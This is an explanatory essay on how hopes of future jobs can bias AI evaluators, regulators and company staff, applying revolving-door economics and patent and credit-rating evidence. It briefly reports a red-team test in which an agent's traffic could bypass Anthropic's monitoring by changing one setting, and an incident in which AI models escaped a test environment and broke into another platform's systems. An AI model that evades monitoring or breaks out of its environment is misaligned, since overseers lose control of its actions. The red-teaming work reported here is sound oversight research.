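# How expected future jobs affect safety decisions by AI staff

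## The decisions at stake and the jobs AI staff may take next

People who build, test or oversee advanced AI systems may expect their next job to be at another organisation in the same field, such as a rival company, a regulator, an evaluation body or a start-up. Economists use the term career concerns for the way wanting to impress future employers affects people's behaviour now. The revolving door is the movement of staff between firms and the bodies that judge or regulate them. In AI safety, the worry is that someone who hopes for a job at a company will treat it leniently. Direct evidence of this is scarce, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements. Most of the measured evidence therefore has to come from other professions.

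For example, an evaluator at a non-profit that tests AI models before companies release them might be checking whether a new model can help an amateur break into a computer network. In 3 of 20 attempts, the model produces a plan that looks workable. In the other 17, it refuses or makes mistakes that would make the attack fail. She cannot yet tell whether the three plans would work outside the test. The model's developer is her prospective employer, meaning an organisation that a person hopes or expects to work for, whether or not talks have begun. She has not applied for a job there, and nobody at the company has asked her for a favour. Because the result is ambiguous, she could write several different reports without lying in any of them, and she might not notice if the prospect of a job influenced which one she wrote.

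### Evaluation, disclosure and deployment

Her hopes could affect what she tests, how thoroughly she tests it and how she words an unclear result. She might run 200 more attempts, ask a network specialist to try out the three plans, or decide that 20 attempts are enough. She might write that the model produced plausible attack plans in 15% of attempts, or that it showed limited and inconsistent ability. Both sentences fit the data but would give readers very different impressions.

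Outsiders can check wording more easily than effort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that suggests how much can depend on effort. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting let an agent's traffic bypass it entirely. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A less persistent tester might have missed them and still handed in a report that looked complete.

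Disclosure is the decision whether to report a risk, and to whom. The evaluator could mention the three plans to her own manager, put them in the private report to the company, publish them, or take them to a government body. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, someone may press to leave a near miss out of a public summary because it caused no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. They also note that METR's public report on the Anthropic test describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix the problems. Without a procedure for whom to tell next, the individual has to decide. Company employees face the same choice when an outside reviewer interviews them, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats their self-censorship as a significant limitation of such reviews.

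In deployment decisions, staff choose whether to support releasing a model or delaying it. An outside evaluator rarely has a vote, but she may have to say whether her results are a reason to delay. Inside the company, the decision often requires judgement. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 stock-market filing that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

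A small bias early in the process can make later decisions look sound. If the evaluator stops at 20 attempts and writes "limited ability", her manager sees nothing to escalate, and the executive approves the release based on a record that appears reassuring. Neither the manager nor the executive has done anything wrong, so someone who searched only for suspicious approvals would miss the bias in the evaluator's work.

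Expected future jobs may also make staff stricter. Under the capture hypothesis, people favour the firms they hope to join. Under the skill-signalling hypothesis, they judge more strictly or accurately because future employers pay for proven skill. Our evaluator may suspect that the company's safety team wants people who find what everyone else overlooked, in which case making the 200 extra attempts is her best way to get hired. Economic theory offers some guidance on when each motive should be stronger.

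### Who makes the decisions and where they may go

Company employees often know about a problem before anyone outside could. They include the researchers who run internal tests, the engineers who build safeguards and the managers who sign off on releases.

A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests its models or audits its practices. Most have queried models through an external interface, but an embedded evaluator has employee-like access inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an external team desks in the company's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Such access should improve the tests, but it also puts the evaluator in daily contact with people who might one day interview her for a job. Charnock and colleagues accept that working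 closely with company staff for a long time could threaten an evaluator's independence, and suggest that her non-embedded colleagues periodically review the findings.

Government staff either test models, as staff at the UK's AI Security Institute do, or write and enforce rules. A rule-writer's leniency can affect more companies than an evaluator's, because a test report concerns one developer, while a weak reporting threshold reduces the obligations of every company it covers, including the rule-writer's prospective employer.

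How a hoped-for job affects these people's decisions depends on what the prospective employer values. What follows is reasoning about incentives, not a set of findings. An evaluator or official who wants to join the AI company they are examining has the clearest reason to judge it leniently, unless the company hires for rigour. An employee who wants to join a competing AI company has less reason to protect her current employer's product, and might even press for a delay that helps the competitor. But the competitor will also want staff who keep confidences, which gives her a reason to stay quiet about a hazard she has seen at work.

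A regulator is likely to value a record of caution and clear written warnings, so AI staff who hope to work for one will probably be more inclined to report safety concerns. They could also be more inclined to overstate them, because a person who calls every ambiguous result dangerous looks vigilant without being accurate.

Evaluation bodies look for faults, so the prospect of working for one might have the same effect. Demand for their work is growing. Illinois, for example, now requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. But these bodies also need access to companies, and developers may not want to admit someone known for public confrontation, even if that person is an excellent tester.

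For staff who plan to found a start-up, the incentives depend on the business plan. Someone who intends to sell AI security tools gains when the public hears about a dangerous model, while someone who intends to build products on a large developer's model needs that developer's goodwill, and perhaps investors who like a history of shipping on time.

### Separating a future job from other influences

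Suppose an evaluator writes a lenient report on a company and joins that company a year later. The expectation of a job there is an obvious explanation, but three other influences could have produced the same report.

If she used to work at the company, loyalty can make her trust its engineers' explanations too readily, or a bad departure can make her too skeptical of them. Either bias exists before the test begins, regardless of what she hopes to do next.

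Many experts on the most capable AI systems hold equity in the companies that make them, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell their shares at short notice. Current employees have a stronger financial tie to their company. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, have a service condition that takes four years to satisfy, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

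Shares and job hopes can create opposing incentives. An employee with unvested stock gains from a profitable release, but if she also hopes to join a rival's safety team, she may gain from having visibly argued for delay. A study that combined the two as "financial conflicts" could report no effect even if both were strong, because they cancelled out. Shares that a prospective employer would grant her count as part of the job's appeal, since she receives them only if she gets the job.

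The evaluator's organisation may also want the company's next contract. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe future work or continued access depends on the result, even when payment does not. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out a similar conflict when a reviewer sells the company other services. This pressure affects the whole organisation, including an evaluator who plans to stay until she retires.

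Each influence should produce a different pattern of leniency. If future jobs are the cause, people who expect to move should be more lenient than colleagues on the same contract who do not. They should favour the companies they hope to join, and their leniency should weaken when a new rule closes off the move. Contract pressure should affect the whole team. Any effect of owning shares should shrink once the person sells them, and loyalty to a past employer should be visible from the person's first assignment.

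These comparisons are harder than they sound because employment records show only the jobs people took, not the jobs they wanted. An evaluator who softened a report hoping for a job, but never received an offer, would appear to have had no conflict of interest. An evaluator who never shaded a result may also appear biased if a company hires her because she already shared its view of the risks. A later move is therefore weak evidence of earlier bias by itself.

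The remedies differ as well. Selling shares does nothing about a hoped-for job, and a ban on joining the company does nothing about the next contract. Four arrangements bear on future employment in particular:

- Recusal means stepping aside from a decision in which one has a personal interest.
- A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving a post, or finishing a task, during which certain jobs or activities are off limits.
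- A look-back review is a re-examination of a person's past decisions about a firm after that person joins it.
- A non-compete clause is a contract term that bars an employee from working for a rival for a time after leaving.

Companies use non-compete clauses to protect themselves from rivals, but the clauses also change which jobs an employee can realistically expect, and so whom she has reason to impress.

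### Why AI is exposed

Pay at AI companies is very high. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees. Anthropic's personnel costs exceed $100,000 per employee per month, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* valued the company's outstanding employee options and stock units at $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee, assuming a price of $83 a share.

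That last figure is a poor guide to what a newcomer could expect. It is a gross average that includes options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, a price from a much earlier stage of the company's growth. It reflects the shares that present staff hold more than the appeal of a future job. OpenAI's yearly average is a closer measure of that appeal, though it too combines executives with junior staff. Taken at face value, it implies that a friendly report that raised an evaluator's chance of a job by five percentage points would be worth $75,000 a year to her in expected stock. The temptation also depends on what she earns now, which these figures don't include.

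Companies have also been hiring fast. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. More than four in five of its staff at that date had therefore joined within the previous 21 months. Many may have come from universities or ordinary software firms, so the growth doesn't show how often evaluators or officials join the company, but it does make it reasonable to hope for a job there. Staff can also leave, and Anthropic's filing lists the possible loss of key staff as a business risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

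The pool of experts is small. By informal estimates, which rest partly on guesswork, roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about half of them in policy and other non-technical work. Only some of these people could examine a leading developer's internal systems. The shortage was evident in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated on site for six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incident was so large that the investigators had to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

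In such a small field, an evaluator may well know the people whose work she is judging, and her reputation, whether for being difficult or for being good, can reach most of the employers she might want to work for. The shortage of evaluators also makes strict rules hard to apply. Charnock and colleagues think that cooling-off periods could make evaluators harder to recruit, and that excluding everyone with earlier ties to a leading developer would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive, people who have recently left such a company could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone else leads it.

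## What economic theory predicts

Economists have modelled how the hope of a future job affects managers, utility regulators, credit-rating analysts and bank supervisors. None of these models covers AI staff, so they need some adapting before they can be applied to an evaluator with 20 ambiguous test runs. Their predictions also differ on whether she will be too lenient, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a prospective employer wants and can see.

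### How employers judge ability

A company that might hire the evaluator cannot see how able she is. It sees only some of her results and has to guess how far each one reflects ability, effort or luck. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models this problem. In the model, employers set each period's wage by what they expect the person to produce, based on her past performance, and no contract ties pay to results. Holmstrom calls this an "implicit contract" because good work now raises later pay even though nobody has promised that it will.

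In the simplest version there are two periods, and the first period's result is

result = ability + effort + luck.

Employers begin with an estimate of her ability. They can't observe her effort, but they can work out how hard a person in her position would choose to work. They subtract that expected effort from the result and treat what remains as a noisy reading of her ability. Their new estimate is a weighted average:

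new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (result − expected effort).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is large when employers know little about her and luck plays a small part in results. One extra unit of effort raises the result by one unit and her next wage by w. She adds effort until the burden of another unit would outweigh that raise. Employers expect this effort and subtract it from her result when they judge her ability, so on average they don't overestimate her. But she still has to make the effort, because they would read a weaker result as a sign of low ability.

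The incentive to impress future employers is strongest early in a career. Suppose employers give their initial estimate of a worker's ability the same weight as one observed result. Her first result then has a weight of one half, so a performance 10 points better than they expected raises their estimate by 5 points. By her tenth result the weight is one eleventh, and the same surprise raises their estimate by less than 1 point. If the model carries over to AI, a junior evaluator has more reason than a well-known one to think about how a report will look to future employers.

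In this simple version of the theory, more effort produces more of what the employer wants. An evaluator's work is harder to judge. Future employers may see a published report, a conference talk or how she behaves in meetings, but none of these shows whether she should have made another 200 attempts.

### Visible results and unseen prevention

Suppose a safety engineer at an AI company can spend her week either building a test that the company will publish under her name or searching the monitoring system for gaps like the one METR found at Anthropic. If she closes a gap before anything gets through it, no incident follows, so an outside employer can't tell her week from one in which there was no gap to close.

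Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when pay rewards only one of a worker's tasks. In their main model, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on, so she puts each extra hour where it earns the most. If only the visible task carries a bonus, she spends no time on the hidden one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if he neglects those qualities entirely. They prove that the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum and no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The proof depends on people being willing to do some work without extra pay. On a fixed sum, the builder will divide his time however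 the owner asks, but a bonus would lead him to spend all of it on finishing on time. The same concern arises when schools pay teachers by test scores. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

An AI company could pay its safety engineers a flat salary, but it can't remove the rewards that other employers offer for visible work. A better chance of a well-paid job elsewhere affects an engineer much like a bonus for that work, except that her own company didn't choose it. This is the simplest reason to expect future job prospects to distort safety work, even without favouritism or bad faith.

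The distortion depends on the two tasks competing for her time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where doing more of one makes the other easier, so a reward for the visible task can increase both. For example, an engineer who builds public tests may learn how the system fails and then find hidden gaps faster. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether publishing crowds out prevention in AI safety, and the answer may differ between teams.

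Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also suggests that employers should separate jobs by how easily they can measure the work, with strong rewards in the measurable jobs and weak ones in the rest. An AI company might assign published tests to one team and quiet maintenance of safeguards to another. Career concerns would make the second team hard to staff, because its members would have little work to show future employers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should limit outside activities most tightly where inside performance is hardest to measure. They had in mind personal business on company time, but similar logic applies to limiting which jobs an evaluator may take next.

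### Jobs as payment for leniency

In the theories discussed so far, the prospective employer wants an able worker, but under the capture hypothesis it wants a favour. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) traces this view to papers by Stigler, Peltzman and Eckert published between 1971 and 1981, and contrasts it with later models in which firms hire for expertise.

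Brezis and Weiss (1997) formally modeled regulatory capture. In their model, a firm compares its gain from lax regulation with the cost of winning over the regulator. Open bribes are too dangerous, so the firm offers her a job after she leaves office, at a higher wage than she could earn elsewhere. The extra wage is an "implicit bribe". Her official salary doesn't affect the bargain, because she receives it whether she is strict or lenient.

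A company and an evaluator never have to discuss trading leniency for a future job. An evaluator who sees the company hire three agreeable colleagues and no difficult ones can infer that being agreeable would improve her own chances. This makes the practice hard to police, because an investigator looking for an agreement would find none.

Rewarding lenient evaluators with jobs is also a fragile practice, because the company benefits when the lenient report comes out and no longer needs anything from the evaluator by the time she applies. It has a reason to keep its side of the bargain only if other evaluators are watching and it will need their goodwill later. Capture should therefore be stronger at companies that face repeated evaluations and hire often than at a company that expects one test. Hiring a lenient evaluator is also expensive if she turns out to be bad at the job, which adds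 to the costs in Brezis and Weiss's comparison.

DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that banning regulators from moving to industry jobs can solve the problem of regulatory capture. But firms then lose access to people who understand regulation, and agencies may have to pay more, because some recruits accept low salaries in the expectation of a lucrative job afterwards. DeChiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional restriction designed so that skilled regulators don't necessarily lose good career opportunities.

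### Jobs as payment for skill

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, considers a regulator who may later work for the firm she regulates, and who may also strike a private deal with it while in office. He finds that both possibilities can benefit the public, for two reasons. If the firm values knowledge of its industry, she has a reason to acquire that knowledge early, which makes her a better regulator in the meantime. She may also regulate more aggressively to demonstrate her expertise, because the firm can't see it directly.

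The signalling result holds only if aggression is evidence of skill. Finding a subtle flaw in a company's safeguards is good evidence, because it is difficult and the company's own engineers can confirm that the flaw is real. Refusing to approve anything shouldn't impress them, since anyone can do it. An evaluator who follows Che's logic would therefore try to be right about hard cases, and would be strict only where that demonstrated her understanding.

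Che also shows that private deals between regulators and companies can leave the public better off. A regulator can sell her silence only if she has found a problem, so the hope of a deal gives her a reason to look harder, and sometimes the negotiation fails and she reports what she found. With invented numbers, suppose that an honest regulator with weak incentives finds 20% of problems and reports them all, while one who hopes for a deal finds 50% and sells her silence on half. The public then learns of 25% of problems instead of 20%. If she sold her silence on two thirds, the figure would fall to about 17%, and the public would be worse off. This is a poor argument for tolerating collusion over a severe AI hazard, because the problems that companies would pay most to hide may well be the ones that matter most.

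Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), in *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, modelled analysts who begin at a credit-rating agency and then either stay or move to a bank. The agency can reward accuracy through incentive contracts, but it gains nothing from an analyst's skill once she has left. In their model, ratings become more accurate when the agency monitors its analysts more closely or when banks become more profitable. A more profitable bank gains more from a skilled recruit, so skill is worth more to an analyst who might move there.

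A rising chance that an analyst will leave has a less predictable effect on accuracy, which can improve over one range of probabilities and decline over another. This could happen because an analyst who is likely to move has more reason to build skills that a bank will pay for, while her agency has less reason to invest in someone it expects to lose. The same tension could arise at a non-profit AI evaluator whose best staff rarely stay two years.

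Under the capture hypothesis, the large stock awards at leading AI developers make the implicit bribe bigger and evaluations less reliable. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, however, higher profits at the hiring firm make evaluations more accurate. Pay figures alone can't show which applies, and the evidence from credit-rating agencies is mixed. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found inflated ratings for analysts' future employers, while Kempf (2020) found that accuracy improved as analysts became more likely to be hired by a bank.

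Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also found that the prospect of future jobs can help, but for a different reason. He modelled a utility and its regulator as players in a repeated game, where each can respond to what the other did before. A utility has to spend heavily on equipment before it knows what prices it will be allowed to charge. If its managers and the regulator have fixed terms that end together, neither can reward or punish the other afterwards, and the firm invests very little. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs at the firm can sustain cooperation, which improves the firm's performance.

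The result has only a loose parallel in AI. An evaluator doesn't set prices, but a developer that opens its systems to her risks her misusing what she learns. If she might want to work there one day, the developer may trust her with more access. But Salant judged success by the regulated firm's performance, and a developer can perform very well even if its safeguards work poorly. So the kind of cooperation that gets a power station built might look like capture in a decision about whether to delay a model.

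### Who stays in oversight

In Che's model and in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's, the worker can't change her own probability of switching sides. In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) let people choose where to work and ask which ones become regulators.

In the model, workers have either high or low skill, and skill is equally useful in banking and regulation. Banks compete until each banker earns what he produces. Regulatory agencies have a fixed budget and try to get as many useful reports from it as they can. Their staff also get a non-pay benefit, such as a sense of public purpose. Bankers have chances to profit from misconduct, but in the main case the expected profit is smaller than this non-pay benefit.

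In a numerical example from Bond and Glode, a high-skill worker succeeds two thirds of the time and a low-skill worker one third of the time, and each success is worth 300 to a bank. Banks therefore pay them 200 and 100 on average. Workers find regulation more pleasant, which is worth 50 to them, so an agency can attract the same people for 150 and 50. The high-skill regulator costs three times as much as the low-skill one but is only twice as productive, so each useful report costs the agency 225 from a high-skill worker and 150 from a low-skill one. The agency therefore hires every low-skill worker it can get before considering high-skill ones.

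The result holds even when agencies have generous budgets, because it comes from the benefit that makes the job attractive. When banks become more profitable, they draw the most capable people out of regulation, the remaining regulators have more bankers to supervise, and misconduct rises. Weak enforcement can also make banking more attractive, so agencies have to pay more for each recruit and can afford fewer, which weakens enforcement further.

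A second version of the model has two career stages and produces a revolving door, with some regulators later moving to banks. Working in regulation makes a young person more likely to become highly skilled, and moving to a bank later has a cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank would pay high-skill regulators 40 more than they earn now and low-skill regulators 20 more, and that moving costs 30. Only the high-skill regulators would gain by leaving. Banning such moves would keep them in regulation, but it would also remove one reason for young people to start there, so the agency would have to raise pay to attract them.

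In Bond and Glode's model, oversight is weaker because of who does it, not because anyone softens a report to please a future employer. A rule that made every evaluator impartial therefore wouldn't help. The central assumption, that overseers value the work for more than its pay, may fit non-profit AI evaluators quite well, since many people presumably join them because they care about the work. The assumption that skills transfer equally between oversight and industry jobs is less certain, because someone who is good at breaking an AI model's safeguards may not be equally good at training a model.

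Bond and Glode also suggest, without working the idea out in full, that successful bankers may move the other way and finish their careers in public service, because money matters less to someone who already has plenty. AI employees who have grown rich on company shares could do the same. They would have little reason to try to please a future employer, though any shares they kept would create a separate conflict of interest.

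### Complex rules and quiet decisions

Besides being lenient or strict, an official might improve her job prospects by making rules complicated. Che argued that regulated firms need regulators' expertise to keep down the cost of complying with rules. If so, complicated rules make her knowledge more valuable, and she needn't favour any firm when she helps write them. The rules could be demanding on paper and still contain exceptions and reporting formats that only a former insider can navigate.

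*The Revolving Door* (Brezis and Cariolle, 2017) presents a related model of "bureaucratic capital", which regulators build up in office and bring to the firms that later hire them. Firms differ in how much of it they can obtain, so the revolving door widens the profit gap between them. In AI, the largest developers could most easily afford to hire the people who wrote a complicated reporting rule, while smaller developers would have to work out the rule themselves.

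Complexity can attract people to regulation even if no one created it for personal gain. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They suggested that people may enter regulation when rules are multiplying in order "to get schooled in the new complexity", as quoted in the press report *What Drives the Revolving Door Between the Government and Wall Street?* To show that officials add complexity for their own benefit, a researcher would have to find that officials with better prospects in industry write more complicated rules than colleagues working on the same problem.

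Officials may also be lenient to avoid criticism, even if they have no interest in joining the firm. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) describes public-spirited officials who want to look competent. Firms complain loudly about unfairly harsh decisions but keep quiet about undeserved favours, so these officials may give way in doubtful cases. Leaver's data on American utility commissions fitted this explanation better than regulatory capture.

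An AI evaluator might soften an ambiguous finding because a large developer can dispute her methods in public. This motive would apply even if she would never work for that developer. To separate it from capture, researchers would have to compare prospective employers with other companies that are equally able to complain.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has found signs of a flaw in a developer's safeguards and can either report it fully or play it down. Playing it down raises her chance of a job at the developer by five percentage points. The job would pay $300,000 a year more than she earns now, for four years, so her expected gain is 5% of $1.2 million, or $60,000. There is also a 10% chance that the hidden flaw will surface and cost her $500,000 in lost earnings and reputation, which is an expected loss of $50,000. In purely financial terms,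 playing the flaw down has an expected net gain of $10,000.

| Situation | Expected gain from leniency | Expected loss | Choice that pays |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No restrictions | $60,000 | $50,000 | Play it down |
| One-year bar on joining the developer | $45,000 | $50,000 | Report fully |
| Look-back review raises detection to 15% | $60,000 | $75,000 | Report fully |
| Developer doesn't care whether she was lenient | $0 | $50,000 | Report fully |
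| Developer prefers strict evaluators | −$60,000 | $50,000 | Report fully |

A one-year bar removes a quarter of the gain and reverses her choice. Any bar longer than eight months would also reverse it. But a one-year bar works only if it cuts her time at the developer from four years to three. If the developer would hold the job open and still employ her for four years, the bar only delays the $60,000, and she may still gain from leniency.

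The look-back review also reverses the choice, but it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. It takes place only if she joins the developer, so an evaluator who softens her report and doesn't get the job faces no extra scrutiny. If leniency raises her chance of joining from 20% to 25%, a review follows a lenient report only a quarter of the time. To lift the overall chance of detection from 10% to 15%, the review would have to uncover the flaw in 30% of the cases where it takes place.

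Both measures work here because the gain and the loss were already close, but they can fail when the pay gap is larger. If the job paid $1.5 million a year more, roughly the average value of OpenAI's stock awards per employee in 2025, the expected gain would be $300,000. A one-year bar would reduce that to $225,000, still three times the expected loss under a look-back review, so the two measures together would not change her choice.

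Higher pay at the evaluation body can also help. Brezis and Weiss's point that salary has no effect applies to money she receives in either case. If she could keep her present job instead of moving, a permanent raise would narrow the gap, and in this example just over $50,000 a year would be enough. It would also be enough if her conscience kept her from misleading readers for $10,000.

The developer's preferences matter more than any of these measures. If it doesn't care whether she was lenient, the gain disappears, leaving only the $50,000 loss. If it wants strict evaluators, and playing down the flaw would lower her chance of a job by five percentage points, leniency costs her $110,000 in total.

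In that last case a one-year bar, though meant to prevent capture, does some harm. It reduces the cost of leniency to $95,000, because the job that rewards her rigour is now worth less. If a full report requires weeks of unpaid work that she wouldn't do for less than $100,000, the bar would leave her without enough reason to do it.

### Conditions that decide the direction

The models' predictions are opposite partly because they rest on different assumptions about what employers want. Researchers could check which assumption fits, starting with hiring decisions. Even within one developer, the safety team may hire for rigour while a product manager with a launch date prefers an evaluator who was easy to work with. If evaluators respond to these preferences, those who hope to join the safety team should be stricter than those who hope to join a product team at the same company.

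What employers can observe matters just as much. The company whose system is being tested can check an evaluator's findings against its own knowledge of the system, so it may be the best judge of her skill. It usually sees her private report as well as the public one. She could therefore show her expertise in the private report and be lenient in the public one, which would fit both hypotheses. A researcher who studied only one version would see either her rigour or her leniency, but not both. To detect this behaviour, the researcher would have to compare the two versions and see whether they differ more when the evaluator hopes to join the company.

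The expected loss is smaller when errors take longer to surface. Outside researchers may find a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards within days of its release, while the report bearing the evaluator's name is still recent. A flaw in internal monitoring might stay hidden for years, or surface only after she has left the field. In the worked example, if she expects only half of the flaws that surface to do so soon enough to hurt her, the expected loss falls from $50,000 to $25,000. Career-related leniency should therefore be most common where mistakes emerge slowly, and a study limited to faults that became public would miss much of it.

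Competition among employers should weaken capture in decisions about a single company. An evaluator who could plausibly work for any of five developers has more to gain from a reputation for accuracy than one with a single plausible employer, because all five value proven skill but only one benefits from a favour. This effect doesn't extend to officials who write rules for the whole industry, since lenient rules can benefit every developer. A finding of little bias in evaluations of individual models therefore may not apply to rule-making.

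## Employment records compared with earlier decisions

Economists have tested these theories by comparing people's decisions with where they later went to work. They have studied patent examiners, financial analysts, government lawyers and bank regulators, but not AI evaluators. The clearest result is that American patent examiners approve more applications from the firms that later hire them. Credit-rating analysts also show some favouritism, although the prospect of a bank job seems to make them more accurate too. Studies of lawyers and bank regulators found little leniency, but could not test whether anyone had favoured a particular employer.

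### How the comparison works

Suppose a government reviewer approves 80% of Firm A's applications, and Firm A later hires her. The approval rate alone doesn't show favouritism, because Firm A may submit unusually good applications, or she may be lenient with every firm. Researchers therefore make two comparisons, shown here with invented figures.

| Share of applications approved | Firm A | Other firms | Difference |
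|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer who later joins Firm A | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Her colleagues | 72% | 62% | 10 points |

Her colleagues also approve Firm A's applications more often than other firms', by 10 percentage points, so that much probably reflects the quality of Firm A's work. She approves other firms' applications slightly more often than her colleagues do, so she is a little lenient in general. After allowing for both, 5 points remain. Large studies make these two adjustments for thousands of people and firms at once, using each person's usual leniency and each firm's usual success.

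The remaining 5 points could be a favour to Firm A, but they could also have an innocent explanation. People tend to join firms whose work they already rate highly, perhaps with good reason. If the reviewer happened to receive Firm A's best applications, she would have been right to approve them, and they might also have given her the idea of working there. This selection problem affects every study of this kind.

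The reviewer may also simply agree with the firm, like the AI evaluator who already shared a company's view of the risks. Researchers can't observe motives directly, but they can look for patterns that admiration or agreement would not produce. For example, they can check whether leniency rises when firms are hiring, whether it extends to other firms where the reviewer might have worked, and whether the lenient decisions turn out badly.

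### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over one million decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the later careers of the examiners who made them. The estimates that follow come from the July 2024 revision of this working paper.

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many leave for law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years at the office, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 a year, including incentive pay. A patent attorney's starting salary can be as high as $160,000. Supervisors have to approve examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". The cover page of each official letter shows both the examiner's name and the law firm's, so a firm knows which examiners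 have been generous to it.

The office sends each application to a small group of examiners who specialise in that technology, and assigns it within the group roughly at random, so an examiner can't look through the queue for easy applications from a firm she would like to join.

The approval data run from November 2001 to the end of 2015. About 63% of applications ended in a patent, and 7% went to examiners who later left to work in patent practice. These examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's usual leniency and each firm's usual success. On that estimate, an examiner who would normally approve 67 out of 100 applications would approve about 75 if they came from the firm that later hired her.

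Most law firms in the data never hired an examiner, and those that did may have handled different kinds of inventions. Leaving out the firms that never hired one removed about 70% of the decisions but hardly changed Tabakovic and Wollmann's estimates.

The researchers also looked for favours to firms that might have hired an examiner but didn't. They reasoned that an examiner who took a job in Chicago had probably considered other firms there. After removing every application from the firm that hired her, they found that approval rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code, a small postal district. On the strictest comparison, the difference was 8.5 percentage points for the actual employer, 5 for these neighbours and 2.3 for firms elsewhere in the same city.

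This result helps with the selection problem, because an examiner who joined a firm that had sent her good applications would have no reason to be lenient to the firm next door. She might be loyal to the area, though, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at where examiners had gone to university. Examiners tended to take jobs near their old universities. Those who later left the office had also approved more applications from firms near those universities, while those who stayed had not. The check isn't conclusive, because the people who moved back may already have been more attached to the area.

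In years when American firms were adding few jobs, examiners approved applications from their later employers about 7 percentage points more often. In years of strong job growth, the difference was 16 points. Admiration for a firm's work shouldn't vary this much with the economy, but examiners may have more reason to please a possible employer when firms are hiring. This evidence is weaker than the million decisions suggest, because the data cover about 15 years and each year supplies only one estimate.

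Finally, the extra patents appear to have been of lower quality. Inventors and examiners cite earlier patents that a new invention builds on, so economists use citations as a rough measure of quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patents granted to an examiner's later employer received 21–27% fewer citations (19–24% when converted exactly from their models' logarithmic scale). If examiners had granted more patents to these firms because their applications were better, the patents should have earned more citations.

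Examiners also granted broader patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners usually make applicants narrow their claims by adding qualifying words, and the shortest independent claim grows by about 65 words on average. When the applicant later hired the examiner, that claim grew by 12 to 14 fewer words, roughly a fifth less. Errors in the digital text of the claims make this estimate less reliable than the one for approvals.

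These results make capture the most likely explanation for at least part of the difference. Agreement between an examiner and a firm could still account for some of the results, since an examiner with a relaxed view of what deserves a patent might approve weak applications from a firm that shares it. But that would not easily explain the stronger effect in good hiring years or the leniency towards neighbouring firms.

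Tabakovic and Wollmann think examiners may simply avoid annoying someone they may soon ask for a job. They also say leniency need not be the main reason firms hire examiners. A law firm might hire an examiner for her knowledge of the patent office and benefit from her leniency without having looked for it.

### Financial analysts

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Analysts at rating agencies sometimes leave to work for the companies they rate. Cornaggia and colleagues studied these moves in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) by comparing the analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. If a company was a safe borrower, the other agencies should have rated it highly too.

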